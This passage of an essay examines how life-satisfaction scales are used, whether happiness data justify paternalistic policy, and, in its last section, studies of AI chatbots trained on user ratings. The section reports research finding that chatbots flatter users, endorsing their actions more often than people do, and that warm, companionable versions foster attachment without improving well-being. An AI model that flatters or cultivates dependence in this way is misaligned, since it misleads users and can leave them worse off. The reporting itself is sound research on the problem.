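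The meaning of Ruth's own 7 might also change over time. Suppose we could measure satisfaction in fixed units, and she used to give a 10 to a life worth 100 units, so her 7 stood for 70. In her new job she meets people whose lives are better than any she had imagined, and she now saves the 10 for a life worth 110. If she still says 7, she has risen to 77, but her answers don't show the improvement. If she has stayed at 70, she is only 64% of the way up her new scale and will say 6, as if her life had got worse.

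This is different from becoming harder to please. If meeting richer colleagues makes Ruth less satisfied with her own life, a lower answer is correct. But her answer would fall in either case, so we can't tell from the number alone which has happened.

### Ratings and what people do next

People's answers do at least track something real. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed the same people for up to 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia, and compared their ratings of their homes, partners, jobs and health with what happened by the following year. The lower the rating, the more likely people were to move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital. In most cases the probability fell in a nearly straight line as ratings rose. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships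 Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that workers who rated their jobs 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

In nine of twelve comparisons, covering four outcomes in each of three countries, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and marital status. The margins were often small. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation, against 8.9% for the model with the facts. The gap was wider for British job changes, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

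Kaiser and Oswald treat leaving as an unambiguous sign of dissatisfaction, so they use choices to check survey answers. (Hospital visits are an exception, since people often don't choose them.) Someone who thinks workers often leave good jobs by mistake should find the check less convincing. The check also gives no reason to prefer surveys to choices when the two conflict, because it shows only that they usually agree.

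It also doesn't show that different people use the scale in the same way. The stricter estimates compare each person's rating with her own average, so someone who always answers two points higher than everyone else would fit the pattern just as well. Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* quotes Kaiser as saying that it would be useful next to see whether the link differs between groups, such as men and women. If men and women who rate their jobs the same quit at different rates, they might be using the scale differently, but one group might also have fewer other jobs to go to.

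### Rating grey circles

To separate how people feel from how they use a scale, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same thing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call these calibration questions. In one, people see a grey circle and rate how dark it is from 0 to 100. If one person says 60 and another says 75, the difference must come from how they use the scale, or from other factors such as eyesight, screens and carelessness. In other questions, people rate how curvy a line is, or read a description of a situation, such as how well someone remembers things, and rate that person's memory.

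The main sample was 3,358 American online workers, who answered 18 calibration questions and 33 about their own lives. Those who gave higher numbers when rating the shapes also tended to give higher numbers when rating their lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with well-being. For the described situations, the correlation was 0.39, perhaps partly because respondents filled in missing details from their own lives.

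Two numbers describe each person's use of the scale fairly well:

answer = 60 + shift + stretch × (level − 60)

The level is the answer that respondents would give on average if they were all in that person's situation. The shift moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretch spreads them out or squeezes them together. The average shift is 0, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the average stretch is 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Suppose two people are both at level 80. One has a shift of −8 and a stretch of 0.7, and the other has a shift of 8 and a stretch of 1.3:

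first person: 60 − 8 + 0.7 × 20 = 66

second person: 60 + 8 + 1.3 × 20 = 94

The two people are equally well off, but their answers differ by 28 points. If both had answered 66, the first would be at level 80 and the second at about 58.

Yet when Benjamin and colleagues corrected for these differences, the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age, income and marriage barely changed. Such characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in the shift and 14% in the stretch, so most of the variation in scale use is between people within the same group.

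The correction mattered more for ratings of freedom from anxiety than for ratings of life satisfaction. For example, the estimates imply that people who attend religious services more than once a week answer about 1 point higher at level 70 than otherwise similar people who never go, and about 4 points higher at level 55. Average life satisfaction is near 70 and average freedom from anxiety is near 55, so this difference in how the two groups use the scale distorts comparisons of their anxiety ratings more.

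The stretch also affects how many WELLBYs a policy seems to produce. The stretch was about 0.13 larger for unemployed people than for similar people with full-time jobs, so the same real improvement would raise unemployed people's answers by roughly 13% more. A government counting WELLBYs would then unintentionally give unemployed people extra weight.

As a check on the method, respondents rated their own height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. If the ratings followed height perfectly, a one-standard-deviation rise in height would go with a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratings. The observed rise in the ratings was 0.49 standard deviations before the correction and 0.85 after it. But the method corrects only for habits that carry over from one topic to another, which account for about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*,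 Kaiser calls the method a major innovation but would like to see results from more diverse and reliable samples.

Some people also simplify the scale by using only a few of its numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this, and that it has led researchers to consistently underestimate the effect of income on satisfaction. This may partly explain why satisfaction surveys imply such implausibly large sums of money.

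### What respondents have in mind

Calibration questions can't help if people are rating different things. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked people who had answered standard questions about happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder which parts of life they had considered, over what period, and whether they had included anyone else's well-being. What they had considered differed between questions and between social groups, and it did not match what researchers assume. Kimball, one of the co-authors, complains in a summary also titled *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* that some researchers treat the answers as measuring well-being at the moment, while others treat the same data as measuring it over a lifetime.

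Suppose Ruth answers a question about her happiness by thinking about her past month, while her mother thinks about her whole life and how her children have turned out. Even if they both use the numbers in exactly the same way, it would be a mistake to conclude from their answers that one is better off. Small changes to the wording of questions brought people's interpretations closer to the intended ones. This will help with new surveys, but not with answers already collected, such as those from the 1970s.

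### Does a 7 keep its meaning?

One way to test whether people change how they use the scale is to compare their memories with their past ratings. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, describes a study by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik of Germans who had rated their life satisfaction for years. The participants looked at nine simple graphs, including a flat line, and picked the one that best represented their lives. On average, the past ratings of the people who picked each graph roughly followed its shape.

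Plant argues that a changing scale would usually make people's memories disagree with their past ratings. If Ruth's life had improved while her ratings stayed at 7, she should remember the improvement and not pick the flat line. But she might have forgotten how much worse things used to be. Her memory would then agree with her ratings, and both would be wrong. People's memories also matched their past ratings only approximately.

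In a 2022 study, Kaiser used data on about 75,000 people who had said whether their lives were better or worse than a year earlier. About 6,000 of them contradicted their own ratings, for example by saying that life had improved when their rating had fallen. Even when Kaiser assumed that every contradiction came from a change in how the person used the scale, he found that income, unemployment and the other factors he studied still had effects in the same direction. This is good evidence about changes over one year, but weaker evidence about slow drift. If what Ruth counts as a 10 rose by 1% a year, her 7 would stand for about 10% more after a decade, but she would probably never contradict herself from one year to the next.

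Plant also points out that people's ratings recover fully after bereavement but only partly after they become disabled or unemployed. He argues that if people generally adjusted their scales after a shock, their ratings would recover fully in every case. But some events may change the scale more than others. Losing a husband could easily change what a woman counts as a 0. Benjamin and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the recovery after major events is real.

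### Trying to be understood

Plant's main argument is that people have a reason to use scales in the same way, because they want others to understand them. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers and listeners cooperate. If Ruth asks a colleague to get the door, he understands that she wants it closed. Survey respondents can't agree in advance on what a 7 means, so each has to guess how the others will use it. The economist Thomas Schelling posed a similar problem when he asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

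Plant thinks there is a similarly obvious way to use a happiness scale, in which 10 is the most happiness a person could realistically have, 0 is the least, and the steps between are equal. Someone who used a private scale could expect others to misunderstand her. People don't have to work this out, since they pick up the convention as they pick up the meanings of words. Their scales don't have to match exactly either, because random differences cancel out in a large sample.

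Some evidence fits the view that people use scales similarly. When the polling company YouGov asked people to place words such as "bad", "average" and "fantastic" on a scale from 0 to 10, their answers broadly overlapped. But the calibration questions suggest that people agree only loosely, since ordinary differences in how they use the scale can lead them to report the same level as 66 or 94. Plant can accept this as long as the differences are unrelated to the groups being compared. Most are unrelated, but those linked to religion and unemployment would not cancel out.

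A deeper difficulty is that people sometimes have to use different scales to be understood. Plant accepts this for height, because a Dutchman and an Albanian will have different heights in mind when they call someone very tall, and for health, because a healthy 70-year-old is not as fit as a healthy 20-year-old. He thinks happiness is different, since people everywhere know what it is like to fall in love or lose someone close to them. That is plausible for feelings, but life satisfaction seems more like health, because people may judge their lives by what is normal for someone like them. If Ruth told her colleagues that her life was a 7, they might well take her to mean a 7 for someone with their kind of job. Plant's argument therefore supports comparisons of feelings more than comparisons of life satisfaction, which the WELLBY is based on.

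### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons between randomly chosen groups are the safest, because chance gives each group about the same mix of people who answer high and low. But they can mislead if the treatment changes how people use the scale. People who leave Facebook see fewer photographs of other people's holidays, which might lower their idea of a 10 and raise their scores even if they felt no better. An AI system that talked to its users every day might also change how they use the scale. The average can also mislead if people with a large stretch benefit more. Suppose half of a group have a stretch of 1.3 and gain 10 points, while the other half have a stretch of 0.7 and gain nothing. The true average gain is 5 points, but their answers rise by 6.5 on average.

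Comparing the same person's answers over a short period removes any constant shift, because the shift moves both answers by the same amount. But over about seven weeks, only 55% of the variation in the shift was constant. The stretch was steadier, at 89%, though even a constant stretch doesn't cancel out, because it magnifies or shrinks every change a person reports. One person's answers also contain a lot of random error, with a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100 on the calibration questions. Ruth's two 7s are therefore weak evidence that her satisfaction stayed the same. The average change among thousands of people who made similar moves would be much more informative, as long as a new job doesn't systematically change how people use the scale.

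Large groups can differ in how they use happiness scales even if individual differences cancel out. Researchers have tested this by asking people in different countries to rate the same fictional lives, such as that of John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems. Correcting for differences in these ratings lowered Denmark's score by about half a point on a five-point scale and moved it from first to third in a ranking of European countries. In a separate study, a similar correction reversed women's worldwide lead over men, which was only 0.02 points. These corrections are doubtful, because people may disagree about how good John's life is rather than about what the numbers mean. But even a correction as large as Denmark's could not explain the gap between Finland's average of 7.8 out of 10 and Afghanistan's 2.4. Large gaps between countries are probably real, though small ones could easily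 come from differences in scale use.

Comparisons between two individuals are the least reliable. If two people are both at level 60, the difference between their shifts alone has a standard deviation of

8 × √2 ≈ 11 points

For the averages of two groups of 1,000 people, with no systematic difference between them, it is only

8 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.4 points

Dev's 5 and Ruth's 7 are 20 points apart on the longer scale. With random error added to the differences in shift, two equally satisfied people would often be that far apart. Ruth is probably more satisfied than Dev, but it would not be very surprising if the reverse were true.

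## Is it paternalistic to let happiness data override choices?

Suppose a large and careful study found that people who take jobs like Ruth's end up less satisfied with their lives. A government could publish the result, or it could tax long working hours to discourage others from making the same choice. Ruth could hardly object to the publication, but she might well object to the tax, because it would be meant for her own good and she has already decided what is good for her.

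A tax on long working hours would be paternalistic if its purpose was to make the workers themselves better off, but not if its purpose was to keep tired drivers from injuring other people. Paternalism doesn't require force, as Hausman explains in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (2018). A student who refuses to help a friend with a maths problem, because the friend will learn more alone, acts paternalistically without limiting anyone's freedom.

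### From information to bans

Telling people how others fared does not override their choices. A careers website could warn Ruth that most people in her position came to miss their evenings, and she could still decide that she was different. Hausman thinks that informing people is not paternalistic, but he adds that it often fails. Tens of millions of people smoke despite accurate warnings.

Using happiness data to value public goods is also fairly harmless. Ruth can't choose how clean her city's air is, so a government has to choose for everyone. Researchers have used satisfaction data to value clean air, quiet near airports and protection from terrorism. Frey and Stutzer (2011) note in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* that respondents only have to say how satisfied they are, without imagining what they would pay. But the results can conflict with people's own valuations.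 By the Treasury's figures, a scheme that cost £120,000 for each home it saved from sewage flooding would be worth building according to the satisfaction estimate, but not according to what customers said they would pay. A water company that built it and charged customers for it would be mildly overruling them.

Defaults bear more directly on Ruth's own decisions. Her employer could put new staff on a shorter week unless they asked for a longer one. Everyone would keep the same options, but the policy would work through inertia instead of persuasion, and Hausman worries that this weakens people's control over their own decisions. He doubts that the threat is serious, because such methods often have little effect. In one trial, a combination of reminders, payments and support from friends failed to get heart patients to take their medicine more reliably. But pension defaults do change how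 much many people save, so the worry remains.

Defenders of defaults, who call themselves libertarian paternalists, also want people to judge for themselves which choices are better (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2021). A default designed to raise life satisfaction may not respect that judgment, since some people would rather have the extra pay.

Taxes and bans override people's choices most. A tax makes long hours less rewarding even for people who are right to work them, and a ban on working more than 32 hours a week would stop Tom from working 40, whatever his reasons.

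### Who should judge what is good for people?

Robert Sugden thinks governments should widen people's opportunities and leave happiness to them. In his view, a policy should be justified by showing each citizen why she would agree to it, rather than by showing an imagined planner that it raises total welfare. *Informed Preference Consequentialism, Contractarianism and Libertarian Paternalism* notes that this view leaves no room for paternalism. For example, an adviser could tell a citizen that a law would give her more jobs to choose from, but not which job to take.

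However, a council that can afford either a swimming pool or a library can't provide both opportunities, so it needs some idea of how much each is worth to residents. Some people also want fewer opportunities. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people who learn from happiness research that they overrate material goods might vote to bind themselves with a legal limit on working hours. Sugden could accept a limit that everyone agreed to, but a real law would also bind the people who voted against it.

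Relying on choices can be paternalistic too. In *Paternalism in economics* (2013), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Anna Alexandrova argue that standard economic analysis, which judges policies only by how well they satisfy preferences, often recommends deeply paternalistic policies. This could happen without coercion. Suppose a government closes a village clinic to encourage the villagers to move to a city, where they will earn more. Its analysts count the higher wages as a benefit to the villagers, but leave out their attachment to their neighbours because it has no price. The officials are trying to benefit the villagers, but they ignore what the villagers think is good for them.

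Cost-benefit analysis also has to choose whose preferences to count and which ones. If it adds up what people would pay, it gives more weight to the rich. If a smoker buys cigarettes but wishes she could stop, an analyst who counts only her purchases has sided with one of her preferences against the other. So a government isn't neutral just because it ignores happiness data. But if the villagers cared about keeping their village alive, their complaint would be just as valid against officials who moved them to raise their life satisfaction.

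Alexandrova has a different objection to government by happiness score. In *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), she and Singh reject the plan by Frijters and colleagues for central government to rank policies by their effects on happiness. Alexandrova and Singh want ordinary citizens to take part and the measures to vary with the context. In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (2022), Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues argue that what counts as well-being is partly a question of values, so an economist who picks life satisfaction has already settled something that citizens should debate. They also think that experts miss local priorities. A county full of retired people, for example, might have little interest in a plan to attract jobs, even if the plan is popular in the wider region.

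Measuring happiness also has democratic merits. A random survey can include Ruth even if she works late, whereas a public meeting attracts people with free evenings. But she can't use the survey to tell officials that they are asking the wrong question.

Fabian and colleagues accept that some questions need experts. Many people believed that a programme called "scared straight" kept young offenders out of trouble, until a randomised trial found that it had the opposite effect. Debate would not have revealed that. Citizens could sensibly debate what a programme is for and then let researchers test whether it works.

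### When a happiness score becomes a target

If voters judge a government by a happiness score, it has a reason to raise the score as well as to improve people's lives. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, oppose trying to maximise total happiness through direct intervention, partly because politicians who want to be re-elected will manipulate the score if it helps them.

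A small change in who is surveyed could raise average life satisfaction without making anyone happier. Imagine a country of 50 million people whose average life satisfaction is 7. One in fifty lives in a prison, hostel or care home, and this group's average is 4. If the statistical office stops surveying this group, the national average rises to about 7.06. An analyst who mistook this for an improvement in the lives of the other 49 million would count about three million extra WELLBYs a year, worth £39 billion at the Treasury's price.

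Respondents might also answer dishonestly to influence policy. People who live near an airport could all report low happiness to try to stop a new runway. Frey and Stutzer see no reason to expect this as long as the survey isn't linked to a specific policy goal. But that means the answers become less trustworthy as officials rely on them more.

Politicians can also manipulate unemployment and crime figures, but few people conclude that governments should stop collecting them. An independent statistical office could set the questions and choose the sample in advance, and publish the data. Life satisfaction is harder to audit, however. Anyone who doubts the unemployment figures can compare them with tax records, but there is no separate record of how satisfied people are.

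Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, would therefore give the findings to citizens as material for democratic debate, not use them in a formula that decides policy. A manipulated figure would probably do less damage if people debated it before acting on it. People may also value having a say. Frey and Stutzer found that residents of Swiss cantons with stronger rights to vote on laws were more satisfied with their lives. They compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same laws but cannot vote, and concluded that citizens value taking part as well as the results. Cantons differ in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If their conclusion is right, a government that decided by formula could lose some of the well-being it was trying to produce.

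### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

When cigarette taxes rise, people smoke less. This fits two different accounts of smoking. In the "rational addiction" model of economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, smokers weigh the pleasure against the later harm and smoke as much as is best for them. A tax can only make them worse off, since they could have cut down without it.

In the other account, smokers want to quit but keep putting it off. Suppose a smoker gives everything in the future half the weight she gives to the present. Quitting would make her 6 units worse off in the month she does it and 10 units better off later.

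quitting now: −6 + ½ × 10 = −1

quitting next month, as she sees it now: ½ × (−6 + 10) = 2

She plans to quit next month, but then she faces the same calculation and delays again. Suppose the government announces a tax that, starting next month, will cost her 4 a month. Next month, quitting will still be worth −1, but delaying another month will be worth at most −4 + 2 = −2. She will therefore quit, as she now wants to, and never pay the tax.

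People's purchases can't show which account is right, so Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, turned to happiness surveys. They combined 36,421 American answers from 1973 to 1998 and 100,663 Canadian ones from 1985 to 1998 with the cigarette taxes in each state or province. A tax might persuade the happiest smokers to quit, which would make the remaining smokers look less happy. To avoid this problem, the researchers estimated each person's chance of being a smoker from characteristics such as age, education and income. They then fitted an equation like this:

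unhappy = a + b × tax + c × chance of smoking + g × tax × chance of smoking + other characteristics + error

Here "unhappy" is 1 for people who gave the lowest answer and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient g is the effect of a one-dollar-per-pack tax on the unhappiness of someone certain to smoke, relative to someone certain not to. Comparing the two removes anything that affects everyone in a state equally, such as a recession.

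In the United States, g was −0.156. A 50-cent tax would make someone certain to smoke 7.8 percentage points less likely to be unhappy, relative to someone certain not to smoke. This is about as large as the difference in unhappiness between the poorest and richest quarters of the population. In Canada, g was −0.048 for each Canadian dollar. The tax had no clear effect in either country on the share of likely smokers who were "very happy".

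The American effect is suspiciously large, since only 15% of smokers were unhappy to begin with. Gruber and Mullainathan themselves extrapolate that cutting smoking by 60% would remove all unhappiness among American smokers. But few people are certain to smoke or not to. The estimated chance of smoking averaged 46% for actual smokers and 30% for non-smokers, and the effect of a 50-cent tax differs by only about 1.2 points between two people with those chances.

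Taxes on petrol, alcohol and general sales had no similar effect, so likely smokers were probably not just benefiting from how governments used the revenue. In Canada, where the surveys were larger, the researchers could also compare one survey with the next. After tax rises, unhappiness fell among the quarter of people most likely to smoke but did not clearly change among the quarter least likely to. This favours the self-control account, because a rational addict should feel worse at first. However, the surveys were at least a year apart, so a rational addict might have recovered from quitting by the next one.

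Stutzer, however, reports that he and Reto Odermatt used a similar method in European Union countries and found that higher cigarette taxes reduced life satisfaction. Smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied where there was a comprehensive smoking ban. Stutzer's explanation is that seeing other people smoke sets off a craving, and a ban would remove that trigger but a higher price would not.

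The North American results are therefore a reason to doubt that cigarette taxes must harm smokers, but they don't show how high a tax should be. Gruber and Botond Kőszegi estimated that with a separate model of self-control. They put the harm a pack does to the smoker at more than $35, based mainly on standard values for a lost life, and concluded that the tax should be well over $1 a pack higher than the harm to other people would justify.

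An average also hides smokers who enjoy cigarettes, know the risks and don't want to stop. They pay the tax and get nothing for it. Fabian and colleagues complain that researchers who recommend cigarette taxes for smokers' own happiness do not suggest asking smokers what they think. Some evidence of what smokers think does exist. In a 1992 report, eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% expected to have stopped within five years, but only 31% did. But smokers who want to quit may not want a tax. In Bernheim and colleagues' survey on retirement savings, far more people thought a penalty would benefit them if they chose it than if the government imposed it.

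### Adaptation and disability

Smokers who want to quit are at least dissatisfied with something, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum is more concerned about people who report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little. She argues that what matters is whether people can do and be what they have reason to value. A woman who worked with Fabian and colleagues on measuring well-being said she had once thought domestic abuse was normal and not something to be dissatisfied about. If she had reported high satisfaction at that time, it would not have justified leaving her without help.

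Nussbaum has proposed a list of capabilities, including health, education and political participation, that governments should secure for everyone. One objection is that using an official list is more paternalistic than relying on people's own reports. She can reply that the list covers what people are able to do, not what they must do, so a woman with the right to vote may choose not to. This answers much of the objection, although someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

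How far people's own reports protect them from paternalism depends on what they are asked. The Happier Lives Institute points out in an essay that you decide what makes your life go well if welfare is life satisfaction, but not if it is pleasure. So overriding Ruth's choice because she feels tired would go further against her own judgement than overriding it because she had become dissatisfied with her life.

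Disability makes these problems harder, because many people adapt to it, at least partly. The table uses made-up figures to show what follows for a woman who cannot walk and has ten years to live. It assumes that the general public values a year without being able to walk at 0.6 of a healthy year. It also assumes that people who cannot walk rate their satisfaction at 7 and healthy people at 7.5, and that a score of 0 is no better than being dead.

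| Benefit, in healthy years | By the public's preferences | By life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Saving her life without curing her | 6 | 9.3 |
| Curing her, if she would live anyway | 4 | 0.7 |

The public's preferences imply that saving her life is worth much less than saving a healthy person's. Many disabled people would find that insulting, and their satisfaction scores support their view. But the same scores make a cure look almost worthless. Each column has to add up to ten, because saving her life and then curing her gives her ten healthy years. So no single set of numbers can assign as much value to saving her life as to saving anyone else's and also assign much value to the cure.

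The economist George Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel argue that neither feelings nor choices are enough evidence on their own in cases like this. Like the dialysis patients, people may value a cure for reasons other than their mood, and healthy people's choices are unreliable because they overlook how well they would adapt. Even people who have lived with a condition can disagree about how bad it is. In a study by Loewenstein, Ubel and others, people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one as worse than current patients did. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that governments will have to combine evidence from feelings and choices, in a way that depends on the decision.

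For the woman in the table, this might mean using satisfaction scores to show that her life is well worth saving, and her own preferences to decide whether she should have the cure. Her score of 7 is no reason to refuse her treatment if she wants to walk, and a doctor should not dismiss her decision as mere adaptation if she doesn't want an operation. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that theories which correct for adaptation by counting only the desires people would have under better conditions may encourage governments to override people's actual desires.

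### When a defender of choice could accept an override

People who trust choices can still allow a government to correct how someone pursues her goals. *Future Imperfect*, an article on government paternalism, separates overriding a person's means from overriding her ends. If a smoker wants to quit, a tax that helps her do so overrides only her means. A tax on long hours would override Ruth's ends if it aimed to improve her mood when she wanted a career. Officials can't distinguish these cases from happiness scores alone, so they would also need to know what people are trying to achieve.

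They should find this out before they act. Hausman points out that people may approve just as readily whichever way a policy steers them. It would be more convincing if many people had already tried to bind themselves, as smokers do when they bet their friends that they will quit.

The mistake would also have to be common, because officials know little about any one person. Hausman thinks officials can be fairly confident that people often choose badly about food, tobacco and safety, or when enraged or panicked. Officials would still need good evidence that the policy raises well-being, preferably from a randomised trial, and the result should not depend on how people use the scale. It should also be clear that people were not choosing for reasons the scores leave out, such as their families.

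Even then, the government should use the gentlest method that works. In one of Hausman's examples, a cafeteria puts the fruit at the front and the chocolate cake at the back. Mortimer, who has just lost his job and really needs the cake, can still reach for it. A tax would make him pay a little more for the cake, while a ban would prevent him from having it at all. Force is easier to accept when it places only a small burden on people who would have chosen well anyway, as with seat belt laws.

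Cigarette taxes meet several of these conditions, since most smokers say they want to quit and smoking clearly harms their health. The evidence on well-being is weaker, because findings from North America and Europe conflict. A tax to keep people out of jobs like Ruth's would meet almost none of the conditions. She knew about the hours, she may have wanted things that no survey asked about, and a year later she would make the same choice again. The government should publish its study and leave the decision to her.

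## Does an AI that users prefer improve their well-being?

Ruth could also have asked a chatbot whether to take the new job. Suppose she got two replies and had to pick the better one. The first called the move brave and told her she deserved the money, and the second asked how she would feel about seeing less of her friends. If she picked the first, the company that runs the chatbot might use her choice in preference-based training, which adjusts an AI model to produce more responses like those that people, or models used in their place, rate higher.

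Training an AI on users' ratings treats a rating much as economists treat a choice, as evidence of what is good for the person who gives it. But a user who rates a reply within seconds doesn't yet know how its advice will turn out. If highly rated replies also leave users better off, companies have little reason to train on anything else. Otherwise, they may be building something that people like but don't benefit from.

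Raters can at least try to consider the long run. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline from the forum Reddit. The raters ranked replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But they were predicting what would help strangers, and nobody checked whether the advice helped.

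### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems.

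The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, discussing a personal issue left people 0.09 units worse off on this score than discussing a hobby, perhaps because it reminded them of their problems. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better.

Talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem did no more for people's well-being than talking to it about a hobby, as the control group did. Everyone in the trial had one of these conversations, so the trial can't show whether either was better than none. GPT-4o also gave the control group tips about their hobbies, and about 60% said they had followed them. Following a hobby tip, such as joining a choir, might have done as much good as following personal advice, such as going to bed earlier.

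People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Some people may have been ready to make changes in their lives, and would have felt better whatever GPT-4o told them.

Three weeks is also too soon to judge much career advice, since someone who took a job like Ruth's would barely have started it. The researchers also did not compare advice that people liked with advice they liked less. Their result is a reason to doubt that AI advice improves well-being much, but it doesn't show whether the advice people rate highly is the advice that helps them.

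### Companionable chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the ratings themselves in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how much a chatbot behaves like a friend, which users tend to like. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and impersonal. The warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

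The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the companionable versions on average 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. They preferred moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some of them off. They did not find the companionable versions more helpful.

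In the first conversation, people rated the companionable versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Attachment increased over the same period. People who talked to a companionable version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They were also about 6 points more eager to seek companionship from AI in future.

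About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some would fit this pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate, so comparing the companionable and cold versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a companionable version instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern.

None of this improved people's mental health or social lives. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into an emotional health score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into a social health score.

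| Effect of companionable versions compared with cold ones | Estimate (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The first result is fairly precise. Its interval just excludes an effect on emotional health of 0.06 standard deviations, which is how much leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state. The second result is less precise, since a small benefit to people's social lives remains possible.

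Both rows compare one chatbot with another. To see what daily use did, Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. People who discussed personal and emotional topics every weekday ended the month with about the same emotional health as those who had one conversation. Those who discussed politics every weekday did slightly better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

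Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which companies typically use in training, systematically overstate how much people will approve of companionable models in the long run. A company that asked people after one conversation would find an advantage for these models nearly three times as large as it would find after a month. Later ratings would still favour the companionable versions, because people found them more engaging even at the end, though these versions had no measurable benefit for users' well-being. Asking a different question might help more, since ratings of helpfulness did not favour the companionable versions.

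Companies also try to make chatbots more appealing by giving them information about each user. When Luettgau and colleagues did this, people followed the advice slightly more often and reported slightly higher well-being weeks later, though no higher than among people who had talked about hobbies. Kirk and colleagues found that letting the model remember earlier conversations made no difference to people's emotional or social health.

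*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of a survey the user had filled in, and one had neither. People grew to feel closer to their chatbot at about the same rate in all three groups. Those whose chatbot had a memory or had neither feature became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot had the survey summary did not. The researchers did not measure well-being directly. Being less comfortable asking friends for advice could eventually make someone lonelier, but five days is too short to tell.

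### Flattering answers

Users may also prefer a sycophantic chatbot, one that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy is common. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some participants got replies that supported what they had done, and others got replies that criticised it.

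Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. But flattery also made them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. In the conversations about real conflicts, it raised their belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

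Cheng and colleagues describe participants' willingness to return as a sign of dependence, but what people intend after one exchange is weak evidence of a habit. The experiments also had no neutral replies, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery. The researchers did not measure participants' well-being. An apology may mainly benefit the person who receives it, but if Ruth lost a friend over a quarrel she could have mended, she would be worse off too.

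In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often involving something unwise they had done or were considering. People given the flattering version rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better straight after them, but by the end of the study their general mood was no better than that of people given the other versions.

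They were also less satisfied with their social lives. They spent just as much time with other people as those who had used the neutral version, but rated their interactions 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70. They may have enjoyed their friends' company less because the chatbot understood them with so little effort. Or they may have enjoyed it as much as before but come to expect more of a conversation they would rate a 6.

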